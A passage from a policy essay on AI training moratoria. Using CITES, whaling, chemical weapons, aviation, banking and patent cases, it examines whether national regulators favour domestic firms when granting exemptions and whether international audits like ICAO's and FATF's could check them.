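The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, checks the amounts of chemicals but doesn't decide whether a project deserves its permit. A state that plans to operate a single small-scale facility must send the OPCW details of it (OPCW, 2020). For a new facility, the details are due at least 180 days before it starts work. Inspectors visit the facility and compare its records with the declared amounts. The smallest laboratories are exempt from both declarations and inspections.

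The same note covers chemicals that the parties had just added to Schedule 1. The existing declaration rules applied to these chemicals as soon as the change took effect, so states didn't have to negotiate a separate permit system for each new substance.

Much still depends on national law. The OPCW (2024) tracks which states have legislation for licensing Schedule 1 facilities, and it counted 119 of the convention's 193 parties as having full legal protection for confidential information. Developers who had to reveal the design of a training run would care a great deal about whether their country had such protection.

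### Why the results differ

Each regime leaves the permit to the national government, so the differences have to come from the rules around it.

| | CITES, Appendix II | Research whaling | Schedule 1 chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding required before approval | Export won't harm the species | No separate finding | No separate finding; purpose must be on a fixed list |
| Who judges the application | National Scientific Authority | The government; foreign scientists only comment | The government |
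| Ceiling | Usually national, sometimes agreed in the Review | Chosen by the government | Fixed by treaty |
| Outside check | Review of selected cases, usually after trade has begun | Comments beforehand; a court if another state sues | Declarations and inspections |
| Penalty | Trade suspension | None in Article VIII | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures, referral to the UN |

The chemical weapons treaty's ceiling on quantity seems to have made the most difference. Japan could raise its minke whale quota from about 400 to 850 by writing a new research plan, but a government that wants two tonnes of nerve agent has to persuade the other parties to amend the treaty. Its officials may favour a particular laboratory, but that doesn't raise the total the country is allowed. Inspectors can also check whether a country is within the ceiling without judging the quality of its research.

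Chemical weapons are an imperfect comparison for AI, since making sarin under licence earns little money and there are only a few dozen declared Schedule 1 facilities. If nerve agents were as profitable as AI models, governments would resist the one-tonne limit much more strongly.

A required finding helps because it gives reviewers something specific to examine. The Animals Committee can ask Ghana how it concluded that python exports were sustainable. The whaling commission's scientists had many questions about JARPA II, but Japan could issue the permits without answering them satisfactorily. The programme failed once a court examined whether the number of whales matched the research.

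Independent scientific review is less useful when the reviewers cannot stop a permit. The whaling commission's Scientific Committee was more independent of the permitting government than any CITES Scientific Authority is, but it had no power to stop a permit. A CITES scientist does have that power, even when employed by the government. It would be better to give that power to independent reviewers, which none of these treaties does. These three regimes offer little direct measurement of how far regulators favour their own country's firms.

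Penalties matter most when other states can apply them without the offending state's help. CITES, unlike an AI training moratorium, regulates goods that cross a border, so if Ghana keeps issuing bad permits, customs officers in other countries can refuse the snakes exported under them.

### The medical model under CITES rules

If the moratorium copied CITES, the Japanese developer would apply to a Japanese permit office to train its 3 × 10^24 FLOP medical model. A scientific authority, perhaps Japan's AI Safety Institute, would have to find that the training would not create an unacceptable danger. The permit office could then approve the run within weeks, and no rival government would see the code.

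The finding is the first weak point, because the AI institute would have to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A biologist, by contrast, can make at least a rough count of pythons and correct next year's quota if the count was wrong. The institute would also depend on the developer's description of the data, and a company could label a general-purpose model "medical" much as a dealer can label a wild monkey "captive-bred". Inspectors could catch some of this mislabeling by sampling the training data.

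The Review would then come too late. If a developer started training a model on 1,000 H100 chips on 1 January 2028, it would finish in late March. CITES members report each year's trade by 31 October of the following year, so Japan's figures for 2028 would be due in October 2029. If a committee picked the case on the day they were due and worked at the pace of the 2023 round, Japan would receive its recommendations around the end of 2030, more than two and a half years after the developer finished the model.

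A late suspension is still useful for wildlife, because a python population may recover once exports stop. Suspending Japan's right to grant exemptions would prevent the next training run, but it would not undo one that had already finished. Even if the developer deleted every copy of the model, its researchers would still know how to train another.

It is also harder to see who would enforce a suspension. The run uses chips already in Japan, so foreign customs officers have no shipment to stop. Other states could refuse to sell Japan more chips, as Trager and colleagues and Belfield both favour, or block imports of services that use the model. Either penalty would hurt, but a country that makes its own chips and has a large home market could withstand it more easily than Japan. If the Standing Committee hesitated over a zoo in India, a comparable committee would probably hesitate longer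 over an American or Chinese AI company.

The other two treaties offer remedies for some of these faults. The moratorium could borrow fixed ceilings from Schedule 1, for example 10^25 FLOP of exempt training per state each year and no more than 5 × 10^24 in any one run. Japan could then approve the medical model and two more of the same size. The limit on single runs matters more, because one run of 10^25 FLOP would probably produce a much more capable model than ten runs of 10^24, whereas a tonne of sarin is about as dangerous in ten containers as in one. These ceilings would restrict favouritism but not remove it, since the regulator could still give the whole allowance to a national champion.

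Reviewers could apply the test from the whaling judgment before training, instead of years afterwards, by asking whether the planned amount of computation is reasonable for the stated purpose. The developer would have to show that it had tried smaller models, just as Japan should have examined non-lethal methods. If a safety laboratory asked for 5 × 10^24 FLOP and planned to sell access to the finished model, it would have to justify that much computation by the needs of the experiment alone. If a developer used far less computation than its permit allowed, that would count against its next application.

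None of this works unless other states receive the finding while they can still act on it. A notice period like the 180 days for a new chemical facility would give them time, but it is twice as long as the medical model's training. Thirty days might be enough for foreign experts to read a finding and object, if the agreement required the Japanese regulator to answer them before the run began.

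## Do national regulators favour domestic companies?

Giving foreign experts time to object is worth the trouble only if national regulators would otherwise approve too many exemptions. Regulators have a reason to do so even if every official is honest.

### Why a state might approve a harmful run

A government that looks after its own people compares its country's gain from a training run with its country's share of the harm. Let *B* be the run's total benefit to the world and *H* the expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the home state receives a share *g* of the benefit and bears a share *s* of the harm, it approves when

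g × B > s × H

The world gains from a training run only if the benefit is greater than the expected harm. Suppose a run has a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 300, and the home state gets 90 of the benefit and bears 20 per cent of the harm. The home state then has an expected net gain of 30, even though the world has an expected net loss of 200.

| | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
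| Home state | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Rest of the world | 10 | 240 | −230 |
| World | 100 | 300 | −200 |

Suppose a training run has an expected benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 300 for the world as a whole, and the home state would receive 90 per cent of the benefit but bear only 20 per cent of the harm. The home state approves the run because it gains 90 and loses 60, while the world loses 200 overall. The world should refuse once expected harm passes 100, but the home state would keep approving until it reached 450, because 20 per cent of 450 is 90. The size of this gap depends on the home state's share of the benefit divided by its share of the harm, which is 4.5 here. If the two shares were equal, its decision would match the world's. A rule that made the home state pay for damage abroad would narrow the gap by raising its share of the harm.

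The same calculation leads officials to treat foreign companies more strictly. Suppose a foreign company applies to do the same run in the same data centre, and half of the home state's 90 goes to the company's owners abroad instead. The home state would get 45 and still bear 60 of the harm, so it would refuse.

Foreign governments may instead reject runs that would benefit the world overall. If the run's expected harm were only 20, the world would gain a net 80. But the rest of the world would get 10 of the benefit and bear 16 of the harm, so it would vote no. Taking the decision away from the home state can therefore lead to too many refusals instead of too many approvals.

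Economists have studied a similar problem in banks that operate in several countries. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) showed in a mathematical model that national supervisors monitor such banks too little because they fail to coordinate. A supranational supervisor would monitor more, but some banks would respond by changing the legal form of their foreign offices or by not expanding abroad.

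National regulators may not favour domestic companies in practice. Many have professional standards and a reputation to protect, and some are independent of the ministers who care most about jobs and exports. We should therefore look at what they do when a domestic company applies.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether its aircraft are safe. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single faulty sensor.

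American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, the company's own employees checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office supervised them and made the remaining decisions.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals while its oversight office was short of staff and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical features. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's checks. It did not condemn delegation itself, which most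 aviation authorities use.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, was harsher and called the FAA's behaviour "regulatory capture". In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a situation the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees with FAA duties knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with such duties, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

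The FAA also exempted Boeing's 737 MAX from having to include a central display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Newly designed airliners have commonly had one since 1982, but the FAA accepted the company's argument that installing it would be impractical and expensive. According to the committee's staff, the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

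Democratic staff wrote that report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But complaints about Boeing's influence came from both parties. Senate Commerce Committee investigators, working under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran while recertifying the aircraft after the crashes.

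### Who grounded the aircraft first

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. Britain and Australia followed on 12 March, as did the European Union's aviation agency later that day. New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Canada followed on 13 March. The United States was the last major holdout, and President Trump announced that it would ground the plane that afternoon. Fortune (2019) noted that close American allies had broken with a long convention of following the FAA's judgement on airworthiness.

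The Independent reported that some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft sooner, during the investigation. One estimated that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allow. An official said this meant a 25 per cent chance of an accident within 60 days.

Managers decided to wait. The estimate was unfinished and lacked detailed flight data, and Wallace reported for CNN that other data suggested the two crashes had different causes. According to AVweb, officials later said they had wanted better data before deciding. HSToday reported that the US transport department's inspector general found the agency's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual risk process.

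The manufacturer's home regulator acted last, as the incentive model predicts. But the regulators that acted first weren't neutral either. China was in a trade dispute with the United States, and FlightGlobal remarked that people could at first attribute China's decision to politics. The European Union is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The early regulators were right about the aircraft, but they also had less to lose by grounding it.

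### Favouritism or too few engineers?

An overloaded regulator would probably make mistakes with both foreign and domestic applicants, and one without the right expertise would probably do worst on unfamiliar technology. A regulator that favours domestic companies would probably be lenient towards them even when its own experts have seen the danger.

Much of the MCAS failure seems to have come from the FAA being overloaded and lacking knowledge. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so its engineers are very unlikely to have deliberately overlooked what was in them.

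The better evidence of favouritism comes from disputes in which the FAA had the relevant knowledge. House investigators described cases where the agency's technical experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and managers overruled them at Boeing's request. One case concerned lightning protection on the 787. Even these cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often FAA managers overrule its experts on foreign aircraft.

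The problem has also outlasted the political pressure to be lenient, which suggests that a regulator can want to be strict but lack the means. After two crashes and several investigations, the FAA had good reason to look tough on Boeing, but the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective.

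Understaffing and the wrong incentives reinforce each other, because an agency short of engineers has to rely on the company's engineers. They need different remedies, though, since more staff would help an overloaded regulator, but a regulator with the wrong incentives might use them to produce better arguments for approval.

### The same bank under two examiners

To isolate favouritism, researchers need to see different regulators apply the same rules to the same company. American banking provides such a test. Since the mid-1990s, state examiners have alternated with examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation at many state-chartered banks, with 12 or 18 months between visits.

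Both give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can block mergers.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that different examiners gave banks from 1996 to 2010. The examiners took turns on a fixed schedule, so a weak bank could not choose the friendlier one. Any consistent difference in ratings should therefore come from the examiners.

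Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions. On average, the first federal examination produced about 7 more downgrades than upgrades per 100 banks, and the state examination that followed produced about 5 more upgrades than downgrades. The gap was widest for the management rating, which leaves examiners the most room for judgement.

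Agarwal and colleagues then tested several explanations for this leniency. High local unemployment had the largest effect in making state regulators more lenient. Shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. The data did not support corruption as an explanation, or examiners' hopes of getting jobs in the banks.

State bank regulation is close to the incentive model. When a state regulator forces a bank to cut back, the state loses jobs, but if the bank later fails, the federal insurance fund and banks elsewhere share much of the cost. Leniency may have hurt the states too. Those with more lenient regulators had higher rates of bank failure, although a weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures.

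*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) relies on the same difference between examiners. It uses the rotation schedule to study how strict supervision early in the 2008 financial crisis affected banks later.

All of these regulators are American, so the comparison measures the effect of distance from the local economy rather than nationality. The federal examiners were tough on banks from their own country. This is some reason to prefer, for an AI moratorium, a national regulator with no responsibility for local jobs over one that also promotes the industry.

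### Moving large European banks to a central supervisor

The euro area offers a comparison between national and international supervisors. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of about 130 large banks, mostly those with assets above €30 billion. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller banks. The rules stayed the same for both groups.

In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) used German records of individual loans to see how risk weights changed. These percentages determine how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. Large banks calculate them with their own models, which supervisors approve. A bank that reports a lower weight can lend more with the same capital, so it has a reason to make its loans look safe.

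The comparison used companies that borrowed from both a large bank and a smaller one. If the borrower became riskier, both banks should have noticed. After the ECB took over, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the smaller banks' weights for the same borrower. On a €100 million loan with a capital requirement of 10.5 per cent, a 7-point increase adds about €735,000 to the capital a bank must hold.

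National supervisors had been more lenient with the large banks. Before the ECB took over, those banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, yet their loss rates on these loans were 0.6 points higher. That difference disappeared under the ECB. The German supervisor had not given similar help to banks with high losses, so the leniency seems to have depended on a bank's size rather than its distress.

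The ECB's supervisory teams provide a further test because some have more staff from the bank's home country than others. If a bank has a subsidiary in another euro country, that country sends staff to the team, while a similar bank whose foreign subsidiaries are outside the euro area has a more domestic team. Banks with fewer supervisors from their own country reported higher risk weights. This is the clearest sign in either banking study that home-country officials are easier on their own banks, because the banks were similar in size and complexity and all answered to the ECB.

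Central supervision also had drawbacks. The large banks' models became worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones among the safer loans, and their estimates of default risk became more alike. Haselmann and colleagues interpret this as lost information, because national officials knew the banks and the local economy better. Large banks also cut lending to the same firm by about 10 per cent more than smaller banks did, and some risky lending moved to the smaller banks that national authorities still supervised. An AI developer might similarly respond to strict international approval by splitting a project into pieces below the threshold.

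In *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (2019), Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues used loan records from 15 European registers to compare national and ECB supervision. They found that ECB supervision reduced lending to the riskiest firms, and attributed this to the ECB's larger and better-qualified staff rather than a change in incentives. This partly conflicts with the favouritism explanation. Staffing might also explain some of the German result, since a large bank's risk models are harder to check, but it explains less well why the nationality of the staff mattered once the ECB was in charge.

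### Cars and patents

Before selling a new model in the European Union, a carmaker needed approval from one member state's authority, and every other member state then had to accept that approval. The carmaker could choose which authority to apply to, and it paid the laboratory that did the tests.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European law had banned such devices for years, but no European approval authority had caught them. The case began when researchers at West Virginia University ran road tests and California's regulator followed up on the results.

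Regulators' loyalty to domestic companies became more visible afterwards. In 2016, German officials reported that the exhaust controls on some Fiat cars appeared to shut down after 22 minutes, just longer than the standard test. Italy's transport ministry, which had approved the cars, defended them. The European Commission tried to mediate and then opened legal proceedings against Italy in 2017.

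But favouritism cannot explain everything. In 2016 the Commission also started proceedings against the four countries that had approved Volkswagen group cars, because none had penalised the company. They included Britain and Luxembourg, where the group had far less at stake than in Germany. Approval authorities and test laboratories earned fees from the companies they checked, so they had a financial reason to keep foreign manufacturers as customers too. And Germany did order Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars once the scandal was public.

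Under European rules that took effect in September 2020, national authorities still grant approvals, but they must now also test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The Commission can do its own tests, order recalls across the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Regulators had introduced on-road emissions tests three years earlier, so cleaner cars since 2020 are weak evidence that national officials have become less lenient.

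Patent offices, unlike the 737 MAX reviews, allow a comparison between foreign and domestic applicants. Inventors often apply for a patent on the same invention in several countries, and international law requires each office to treat foreigners and nationals equally. In *Patent Examination Outcomes and the National Treatment Principle* (2014), Webster, Jensen and Palangkaraya examined about 48,000 applications at the European and Japanese patent offices. All were for inventions that had already received an American patent, so weak inventions were less likely to distort the result.

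Domestic inventors were more likely than foreign ones to get patents, especially in technologies in which the home economy specialised. Some of this advantage may come from language, or from inventors putting more effort into applications in their main market, but neither easily explains why the advantage was larger in those technologies.

De Rassenfosse and Raiteri found a similar pattern in China. In *Technology Protectionism and the Patent System* (2022), they analysed about half a million patent applications and found that China's patent office was biased against foreign applicants in technologies the government considered strategic. Governments almost everywhere now consider AI strategic.

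### Regulators that were neutral or strict

Critics have often accused the European Commission of blocking American companies' mergers to protect European companies. In *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (2018), Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick tested this claim on more than 5,000 mergers reported to the Commission between 1990 and 2014. They found no systematic protectionism. If anything, the Commission was less likely to challenge a merger when the buyer was foreign.

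This shows that an authority with great power over foreign companies can use it fairly for decades. But the Commission is an international body, and its officials answer to no single member state. Dinc and Erel's *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2013), a study of large takeover attempts in the European Union from 1997 to 2006, found that national governments widely preferred to keep companies in domestic hands. The Commission's record is therefore a better argument for international approval than for national approval.

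National regulators can be strict with important domestic companies too. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 of the aircraft the next day. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* records that the agency then stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production. The agency's head said it was time to re-examine the delegation of authority. In the same month the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over emissions-cheating devices. This was the largest civil penalty ever under the US Clean Air Act, exceeding the one paid by the German carmaker Volkswagen.

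Both cases came after the harm or violation was known. By that stage, leniency can damage a regulator's reputation, and nobody has to guess whether the company's product is dangerous. Regulators would have to decide on AI training exemptions earlier, when they must rely mainly on the developer's promises and a refusal would clearly harm domestic interests.

### How far does this apply to AI?

The shares in the incentive model would vary widely between AI projects. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population and produces about a quarter of its economic output. Suppose it received half the benefit of an American training run. If the harm fell equally on everyone in the world, *g* divided by *s* would be about 12, and American officials could rationally approve a run whose expected harm was 12 times its benefit. If the harm followed economic output, as damage from cyberattacks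 might, the ratio would be about 2.

A government that believed a training run had a serious chance of killing everyone in its own country would have a strong reason to refuse an exemption, however little it cared about foreigners. Favouritism would then work mainly by lowering its estimate of that chance. This is a real danger because nobody can measure that chance well, and the state bank examiners were most lenient on the component that depended most on judgement.

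Regulators also favour domestic companies more when those companies are important to the country. German supervisors were easiest on the largest banks, and patent offices gave home inventors the greatest advantage in the country's strongest industries. A leading AI developer is large and belongs to one of its country's strongest industries, and its government may also want the model for its armed forces. Regulators therefore seem likely to favour frontier developers somewhat, probably more than the banking studies found. Japan's regulator would face much less pressure over the Japanese hospital model from the earlier example, because the model's success would help patients abroad and its failure would not change Japan's military position.

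Regulators may also be more lenient when they expect other countries to be. In the original example, the home state bears 60 of the expected harm. If officials believe a rival country will approve a similar run that causes half of that harm anyway, refusing prevents only 30. They would then approve even the foreign-owned project, which brings the country 45 in benefits. A few generous exemptions in one country could lower the standard in all the others.

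Governments in a moratorium have a reason for caution that bank supervisors and car regulators mostly lack, because a bad exemption could persuade other states to abandon the agreement. If the home state valued the moratorium at 400 and thought that approving the run would raise the chance of its collapse by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be 40. That exceeds its gain of 30 by 10, so it should refuse. But other governments can react to a bad exemption only if they find out that it was bad.

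## Can international audits keep national regulators honest?

Other governments could check for bad exemptions one at a time, or they could audit the regulator that grants them. Reviewers checking the Japanese medical model's exemption would ask whether 3 × 10^24 FLOP was reasonable for that project and whether the data centre was secure. Auditors would ask whether Japan's regulator has enough engineers, how often its managers overrule them, and whether its past decisions seem justified on review.

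Governments would probably find audits easier to accept, since auditors can work from old files and don't need to see a developer's current plans. Auditors can also spot a pattern that no single case would reveal, such as leniency towards one large company. But audits take place after the regulator has made its decisions, so they help mainly if the prospect of an audit makes the regulator more careful.

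### How an aviation audit works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, began auditing national aviation authorities in 1999 and has now covered 187 of its 193 member states. Its auditors assess whether a state can supervise its airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes the audit method.

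The auditors work from a standard list of "protocol questions", which numbered 790 in the edition that applied from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight, which range from having an aviation law to resolving the safety problems that inspectors find. If a state can't produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors mark it unsatisfactory and issue a finding. The state's score, called effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

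score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Every question has the same weight, so a missing procedure lowers the score as much as a failure to act on a known danger. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The state then draws up a plan to correct the faults, and ICAO closes a finding only after its experts verify the evidence. They can check laws and written procedures from headquarters, but other corrections require a visit. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023, and a team returned in April 2026 to check its progress, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The score rose to 91.45 per cent after that eight-day visit, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

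ICAO publishes country scores online. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that its strongest warning, a "significant safety concern", means a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that ICAO's standards are applied. Publicity alone can have consequences. After ICAO raised such a concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, although ICAO had no power to order this.

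### Laws score higher than enforcement

The world average score rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. Progress was uneven across the eight elements:

| Element of oversight | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Organisation and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
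| Technical guidance | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores in the top five rows, which concern whether a state has set up a system of oversight, improved by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 in the bottom three, which concern whether it uses that system. Passing a regulation is easier than making an airline fix its aircraft, and easier for an auditor to verify.

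Some authorities seem to tailor their work to the audits. In air navigation, ICAO found that they often write their inspectors' guidance to mirror the audit questions instead of explaining what to check and how. More than 70 per cent of states also lacked guidance and working procedures for judging the risk studies that airports submit to seek exemptions from certification rules. Judging these studies is probably the aviation task most similar to deciding on an AI exemption.

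The auditors do mark states down, however. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, 50 scores rose by an average of about 21 points and 39 fell by an average of about 15.

The evidence that better audit scores save lives is suggestive. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found a statistical relationship between states' compliance with ICAO standards and fatalities. Fatality rates were also associated with national income and population. A rich country can afford both good regulators and new aircraft, so the result doesn't show that audits prevent accidents. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 despite much more traffic, but ICAO attributes part of the decline to better technology.

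### What a downgrade costs

The United States penalizes countries whose aviation authorities don't meet ICAO's standards. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed the authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It puts a country in Category 1 if its authority meets the standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't use their own flight codes to sell seats on those airlines' flights.

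India shows how much difference the penalty can make. In 2009 the FAA found that India had too few qualified inspectors, and India narrowly avoided a downgrade by announcing that it would recruit more. Several posts stayed vacant, and the regulator filled gaps with inspectors on loan from the airlines, according to Huttler, Mullick and colleagues at the law firm Pillsbury. An ICAO audit in 2012 also found faults. After two more visits, the FAA downgraded India on 31 January 2014.

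United and American Airlines ended their code-sharing agreements with Jet Airways, and Air India had to delay putting new Boeing aircraft on its American routes. Singapore stepped up its inspections of Indian aircraft. India then solved the problem, which had lasted for five years, in little more than a year and regained Category 1 in 2015.

Mexico took longer to regain its rating. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) records the downgrade in May 2021, and the FAA restored the rating 28 months later. In the meantime, American experts visited several times to help the Mexican authority correct its faults, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Technical help probably matters as much as the penalty when a regulator is willing to improve but lacks expertise.

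According to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA's first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities, but by 2022 about 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The improvement is probably real, but the figure overstates it because the FAA removes inactive countries from the list. A failing country whose airlines stop serving the American market is eventually no longer counted.

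The penalty also works because foreign airlines badly want access to the US market. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed only four entries in Category 2 in April 2025: Bangladesh, Venezuela, Russia and the shared authority of several small Caribbean states. Russia is the only major power among them. The FAA downgraded it in April 2022, weeks after the United States had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, so the downgrade had very little further effect on Russia.

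### Grey lists and bank rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, gets results without controlling access to a market. Officials from other countries rate each country's laws against 40 recommendations and separately rate how well its system works in practice. FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan.

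Banks and investors treat grey-listed countries as riskier, although FATF doesn't tell banks to avoid them. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing to FATF's standard, and attributed this largely to market pressure. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Some of this very large effect may come from other troubles in the listed countries, although the researchers tried to control for them.

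FATF rates countries' laws separately from how well they work in practice, and practice can lag far behind the law. In 2022 it reported that 52 per cent of the 120 countries it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent did this effectively.

FATF gave the United States its lowest possible rating for company-ownership rules in 2016, but the country stayed off the grey list because its other ratings were good enough. Congress passed a law in January 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country.

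The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on capital rules for international banks, has reviewed its members' regulations since 2012 but has no penalty for those that fall short. Several members corrected their rules during reviews, so criticism from peers has some effect. But the European Union kept its exemption of many derivatives from a capital charge, even though reviewers in 2014 gave that exemption as one reason for grading it "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades.

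The committee also tested practice directly by asking 32 large banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans. Most of the answers were close, but some differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio from 10 per cent to as low as 8 or as high as 12. Reviewers would have missed these differences if they had read only the regulations.

### Would an audit have caught the FAA's failures?

ICAO audited the United States in 2007 and not again until July 2024, so the latest audit was more than nine years old when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The United States scored 91 in the 2007 audit, against a world average of 56. The FAA's acting head said the result validated the agency's approach, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008).

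An audit in 2016 might have helped a little. ICAO's standards require states to supervise the people who do checks on the regulator's behalf, and recommend a method for calculating how many staff a regulator needs, so auditors might have noticed that the office overseeing Boeing was short of engineers. They would have been much less likely to discover the danger in the flight-control software, because the FAA itself didn't understand it.

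The 2024 audit is a better test. It came six months after the Boeing panel blowout, and in the same year as the transport department inspector general's critical report on the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The United States scored 89.08 per cent with no significant safety concerns, according to the FAA. Six months later, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided in mid-air. Shepardson reported that American accident investigators eventually concluded that systemic FAA failures had led to the crash. The audit result had given other governments little reason to doubt the FAA, although about one applicable question in nine was rated unsatisfactory and no audit can predict a particular accident.

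The visit was also hard to do well. American officials started preparing 18 months ahead, held mock audits and tried to fix weaknesses before the auditors could find them, according to ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, a set of slides from the American side. Such preparation can bring improvements, but the auditors then see the regulator at its best. They had only nine working days on site, which is about 88 questions a day if all 790 applied.

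The inspector general has found more by looking at individual cases. In 171 of 185 cases sampled at American Airlines, FAA inspectors had accepted an explanation that missed the problem's true cause, according to Aviacion al Dia (2021). Newsday reported that a later audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines ran from May 2024 to December 2025. It found that the FAA had assigned four inspectors to about 521 Boeing 737s. An FAA with good written procedures could satisfy most of ICAO's audit questions and still have both faults.

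### What auditors of an AI regulator should examine

An AI audit should start with exemption files, and the auditors should choose which ones to read. Suppose a regulator granted 40 exemptions in a year and four rested on poor technical findings. A random sample of ten files would miss all four about 30 per cent of the time, and a sample of 20 about 5 per cent of the time. If exemptions stay rare, the auditors can read every file. They should also read the refusals, because the rejected foreign applications may show that the regulator favours domestic companies.

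For each exemption, the auditors would compare the permitted FLOP with the data centre's records and repeat the safety evaluations on the finished model. One wrong forecast would prove little, but if the regulator repeatedly underestimated the danger of domestic companies' models and not that of foreign companies' models, that would suggest favouritism rather than a lack of expertise.

Auditors could adapt the Basel exercise to test for favouritism more directly. They could send several regulators the same hypothetical application, changing only the developer's nationality. Officials would probably recognise a fake frontier project, because so few companies could attempt one, but a fake application for a mid-sized biology model could be convincing.

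A regulator's independence is hard to check from documents alone. Like India's aviation authority, an AI regulator would be tempted to borrow staff from the companies it supervises, since those companies employ many of the people who understand large training runs. Auditors should know where officials used to work and what shares they own, and should interview technical staff without their managers present. The regulator should also have to record every case in which a manager overrules a technical finding, and why.

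Auditors would need access to secrets. They could reduce the risk of leaks by reading only finished cases and by working inside the regulator's offices without taking copies. It would still be difficult to find auditors whom the American and Chinese governments both trust and who know enough to disagree with a developer.

### How often they should come

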